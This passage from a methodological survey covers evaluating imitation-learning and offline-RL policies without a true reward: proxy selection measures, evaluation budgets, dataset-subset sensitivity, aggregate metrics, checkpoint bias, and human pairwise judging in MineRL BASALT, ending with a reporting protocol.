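Hussenot and colleagues compared it with other substitutes for the true reward. They used cloning and two interactive imitation methods to train more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated robot tasks. To imitate a practitioner's search, they drew 25 of 100 settings at random, chose the policy that scored best on one of the substitutes, and checked its true return. They repeated this 100 times for each method and task.

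The best substitute was state divergence, the optimal-transport distance between the states a policy visits and those in the demonstrations. When it was used to choose both the algorithm and the settings, the average return was about as high as the demonstrator's. Selecting by action error did worse, though for some combinations of algorithm and task the chosen policies still earned at least 75% of the demonstrator's return. Holding back demonstrations made little difference, perhaps because the held-back sets had only five trajectories.

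Measuring state divergence requires running the policy to see which states it visits, so it can't be done offline. Hussenot and colleagues used ten episodes per measurement, and at that rate comparing 25 finished policies takes 250 episodes. The episodes don't need to be scored, but on a real robot a person has to supervise them.

Another substitute was the return under the imitation method's own learned reward, which was usually worse than action error. One reason is that some of these rewards change throughout training, so returns from different runs aren't comparable. Fitting the reward once and then freezing it avoids that problem, but the result is still a reason not to choose a policy by the reward it was trained to maximise.

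The demonstrators in this study were trained agents, whose behaviour is more consistent than people's. With human demonstrations, action error can be lower for the worse policy. In the earlier pillar example, driving straight into the pillar has a lower error than always steering left. Action error also penalises a policy for improving on the demonstrator, so it suits cloning better than offline RL.

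*DataMIL* (2025) has a more encouraging result for a related problem, choosing which recordings to train on. On four Meta-World tasks, policies trained on data it selected with a substitute measure were only slightly worse than those trained on data it selected by running policies.

### A declared number of real trials

Most users will eventually run a few policies for real. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov argue that papers should report how performance depends on the number of policies tried, which they call the online evaluation budget. If $N$ trained policies have true returns $V_1 \le \dots \le V_N$, and a user tries $B$ of them at random and keeps the best, the expected return is

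$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{B} - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{B}\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that policy $i$ is the best one drawn. (The paper prints an extra factor of $1/N$, which must be a mistake, since with $B=1$ the result would be the average return divided by $N$.) With returns of 10, 20 and 60, the expected best return is 30 from one trial and 41.1 from two. The formula allows the same policy to be drawn twice. Without repeats, the expected best return from two trials would be 46.7.

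These are the expected returns on the Hopper dataset for different budgets:

| Algorithm | Settings tested | 1 policy | 2 policies | 4 policies | 8 policies | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,826 | 1,986 | 2,062 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 |

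CQL looks best if only the last column is reported, but cloning does at least as well with up to four trials. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also found that cloning does well with few trials in finance and energy management. Cloning's lead in the table is small and partly reflects its short list of settings, because a random choice from three sensible settings is safer than one from thirty that include some bad ones. Having few settings to get wrong is still an advantage for the user.

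The budget also affects how to choose which policies to try. In the same study, random choice could compete with more elaborate methods at small budgets. The difference between a policy's actions and the recorded ones was a reasonably good guide in many environments, and it is the only one of the four offline measures in Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's code that needs no reward.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, object that counting policies hides much of the cost, because it takes many episodes to learn how good each policy is. They count episodes instead. Their procedure works as follows:

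1. Fix a range for each setting and use it for every dataset. A new range counts as a new method.
2. Train 20 policies with settings drawn from those ranges, and record the returns of many episodes for each.
3. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate a user who tests them one episode at a time. The user next tries the policy with the highest sum of its average return so far and a bonus, which is larger for policies with fewer episodes.
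4. After each episode, record the *true* average return of the policy that currently looks best.
5. Repeat the simulation 500 times and plot the average against the number of episodes.

Jackson and colleagues found that no algorithm did well on all nine of their datasets. ReBRAC was best at some episode budget on five of them and IQL on four. Some curves dipped at first, so a few more episodes led to a worse choice of policy. They traced the dips to distractor policies, which have a lower average return than the good policies but a higher maximum return.

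Suppose a steady policy always scores 80 and a distractor scores 100 or 40 with equal probability, for an average of 70. After one episode each, the distractor looks better half the time. With three such distractors, at least one looks better 87.5% of the time. After ten episodes each, a single distractor looks better only about 17% of the time. When few test episodes are available, it is therefore better to test a few policies several times than many policies once.

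The nine datasets that Jackson and colleagues recommend include hopper-medium, where ATAC did better with three wrong rewards than with the true one. Their list is reasonable for comparing offline RL algorithms, but a study of recovered rewards should first test whether learning a good policy from each dataset requires a correct reward.

### Settings, seeds and the size of the search

Researchers often repeat one hyperparameter setting with several random seeds. Omi and colleagues compared the variation between seeds with that between settings for 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Settings caused more variation in 92% of these combinations, or 83% without outliers. The search ranges were wide (the learning rate could vary by a factor of 1,000), so some of the variation comes from settings that few people would use. Among the best quarter of settings, the variation was similar to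 that between seeds. It makes sense to search widely first and then repeat the chosen setting with new seeds.

On the continuous-control datasets, most of the improvement came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle. A small search can therefore find a good policy for each algorithm and still rank the algorithms incorrectly. Omi and colleagues also ran the original code with its published or closest available settings on 49 datasets, and on these, tuning reversed the order of IQL and BCQ.

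A user without a reward can't simply copy this budget. Omi and colleagues scored each trained policy over 100 episodes, so 50 trials require 5,000 scored episodes. If nobody can score them, training 50 policies instead of five helps only if an offline measure can distinguish between the policies.

### The choice of datasets

Changing the datasets can also change the winner. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of their 57 continuous-control datasets at each of several sizes and checked which algorithm came first:

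| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner from the full suite |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 24.70% |
| 12 | 23.80% |
| 15 | 20.80% |
| 20 | 15.45% |

A subset counted as disagreeing with the full suite only if the same algorithm, other than the full suite's winner, came first on both summary measures. About 10% of 25-dataset subsets disagreed. The rate falls partly because larger subsets include more of the full suite, and a subset of 20 already contains a third of it. A new benchmark with 20 unrelated datasets could disagree more often.

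A researcher could easily find a subset of datasets on which a preferred method wins. Among randomly drawn subsets, Omi and colleagues found one of size ten on which Decision Transformer clearly won and one of size twelve on which BCQ clearly won, although ACT led on the full suite. Many papers use about that many datasets. Shin and colleagues had only five datasets that met their test for needing a reward, so any ranking of methods across those five is fragile. Researchers should fix the list of datasets before they see how their own method performs.

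### Combining the scores

One extreme score can dominate an ordinary mean. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For scores of 0, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 200, it is the average of 50, 60, 70 and 80, which is 65. The ordinary mean is 73.75, largely because of the 200.

The optimality gap measures how far the scores fall short of a target $c$ on average, without credit for exceeding it:

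$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(c - x_i,\ 0)$$

With a target of 100, the shortfalls for the same scores are 100, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, and their average, the gap, is 38.75. A lower gap is better. If the score of 0 became −100, the interquartile mean would stay at 65 but the gap would rise to 51.25, so the gap is more useful for detecting disastrous scores. The two measures can rank different methods first. In Omi and colleagues' study, IQL had the best interquartile mean on the simulated running and balancing robots, but ACT had the best gap.

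The interquartile mean can hide differences between recovered rewards. Suppose that nine of twelve datasets give a score of 95 with any reward, and only the scores on the other three depend on the reward. On those three, one recovered reward scores 90 and another scores 10. Both have an interquartile mean of 95, because the calculation discards those three datasets. The optimality gaps, 6.25 and 26.25, show the difference, but it's better still to leave the nine datasets out of the comparison.

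Summary scores also need intervals. For behavior cloning on the six AntMaze datasets, Omi and colleagues report an interquartile mean of 0.222 with a 95% interval of about ±0.34.

### The final checkpoint or the best one

A training run produces a series of policies, called checkpoints. Some papers score the last checkpoint, and others score the one with the highest return. To choose settings, *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each run ten times during training, with ten episodes each time, and used the highest average reward.

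Taking the highest of ten noisy measurements inflates the score. If a policy succeeds half the time and doesn't change during training, the best of ten evaluations with ten episodes each will show a success rate of about 74% on average. Hussenot and colleagues saw cloned policies clearly outperform the expert they had imitated on the pen task, and attribute this to the selection process. Mandlekar and colleagues' robomimic results also come from the best point in training, so they are probably somewhat higher than a user could expect.

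Omi and colleagues score the final checkpoint, with training lengths that they fixed in advance using a few test datasets. This can underrate an algorithm that learns a good policy and then loses it, but a user who can't see the true return would suffer the same loss because they wouldn't know when to stop training. A tester may still choose an earlier checkpoint by a measure that needs no reward, or by true return if the evaluations count towards the declared budget. In either case, the final score should come from new episodes.

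### When no true reward exists even for testing

For many real tasks, a person or a simple program can at least record whether each attempt succeeded, such as whether a can ended up in the bin. The main difficulty is running enough trials to compare policies. If one policy succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts and another in 10, the difference is 25 percentage points with a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be due to chance.

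A success check also ignores how the robot did the task, including whether it knocked over other objects. Hussenot and colleagues warn that a careless measure or a biased human judgement can favour the wrong policies. The check should be independent of the recovered reward. If a vision-language model that can't tell one object from another labels the logged data and then scores the resulting policy, a policy that moves the wrong bowl will appear to succeed.

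Some tasks have no clear point at which the agent has succeeded. The MineRL BASALT competition, first held in 2021, has four such tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen in a village, and building a house that matches a village's style. The tasks have written descriptions but no reward functions. Teams receive human demonstrations and can also let their agents act in the game, so the competition isn't strictly offline.

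BASALT's judges watch recordings of two players attempting the same task and decide which did better. TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft developed for online games, converts these decisions into a score for each agent. It works much like the Bradley–Terry model, but it also tracks how uncertain each score is.

After two years of the competition, the organisers released the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset. It contains 26 million image-action pairs from nearly 14,000 recordings of human players, and more than 3,000 pairwise judgements of people and programs. A developer can ask judges to compare a new agent with players in the dataset, which takes less work than running a new tournament.

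A score from human judges means little unless the judges agree with one another. Raw agreement can mislead. If two judges both choose whichever recording they see first 90% of the time, regardless of its quality, they will agree on 82% of pairs shown in the same order. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each judge gives each answer. The two careless judges have a kappa of 0. Two judges who choose each side equally often and agree on 80% of pairs have a kappa of 0.6. Low agreement may mean that the judges are careless, that the two policies are equally good, or that people want different things from the task. The judges' written reasons can help to distinguish these cases.

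The number of comparisons also matters. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 5 percentage points, so a policy that wins 60 of them is probably better than its rival, while one that wins 53 may not be.

### A protocol

1. Before training, write down the datasets, the range of each setting, the number of settings to try, the length of training and the rule for choosing a policy. Use only datasets that need a reward for the main comparison.
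2. Set aside whole trajectories, with their demonstrations or labels, for choosing between policies. Don't use them to fit the recovered reward.
3. Start from defaults that worked on other tasks, after putting the recovered reward on a comparable scale. Give every agent in the comparison, including cloning and the oracle agent, the same number of settings. If computing time allows, try 25 to 50.
4. Make a shortlist without the true reward. Use action error on good demonstrations for cloned policies, and FQE with a separately trained reward for value-based ones. Watch for cases where the two measures disagree.
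5. Declare a number of trial episodes and spend it on the shortlist, with several episodes per policy. Report performance at several budgets, including zero.
6. Retrain the chosen setting with at least five new seeds, and score the final checkpoints on new episodes, about 100 each in simulation.
7. On a benchmark with a true reward, also report the score with settings chosen by true return, and label it clearly. The difference is the cost of having to choose without the reward.
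8. Publish the score on each dataset, then the interquartile mean and the optimality gap with their intervals. Keep human, scripted and RL-generated data separate.
9. If there is no true reward, use a success check or human comparisons. Hide which policy made each recording, randomise the order, and match the starting conditions. Include a cloned policy and a human demonstrator among the players, and have two people judge some of the pairs so that their agreement can be reported.
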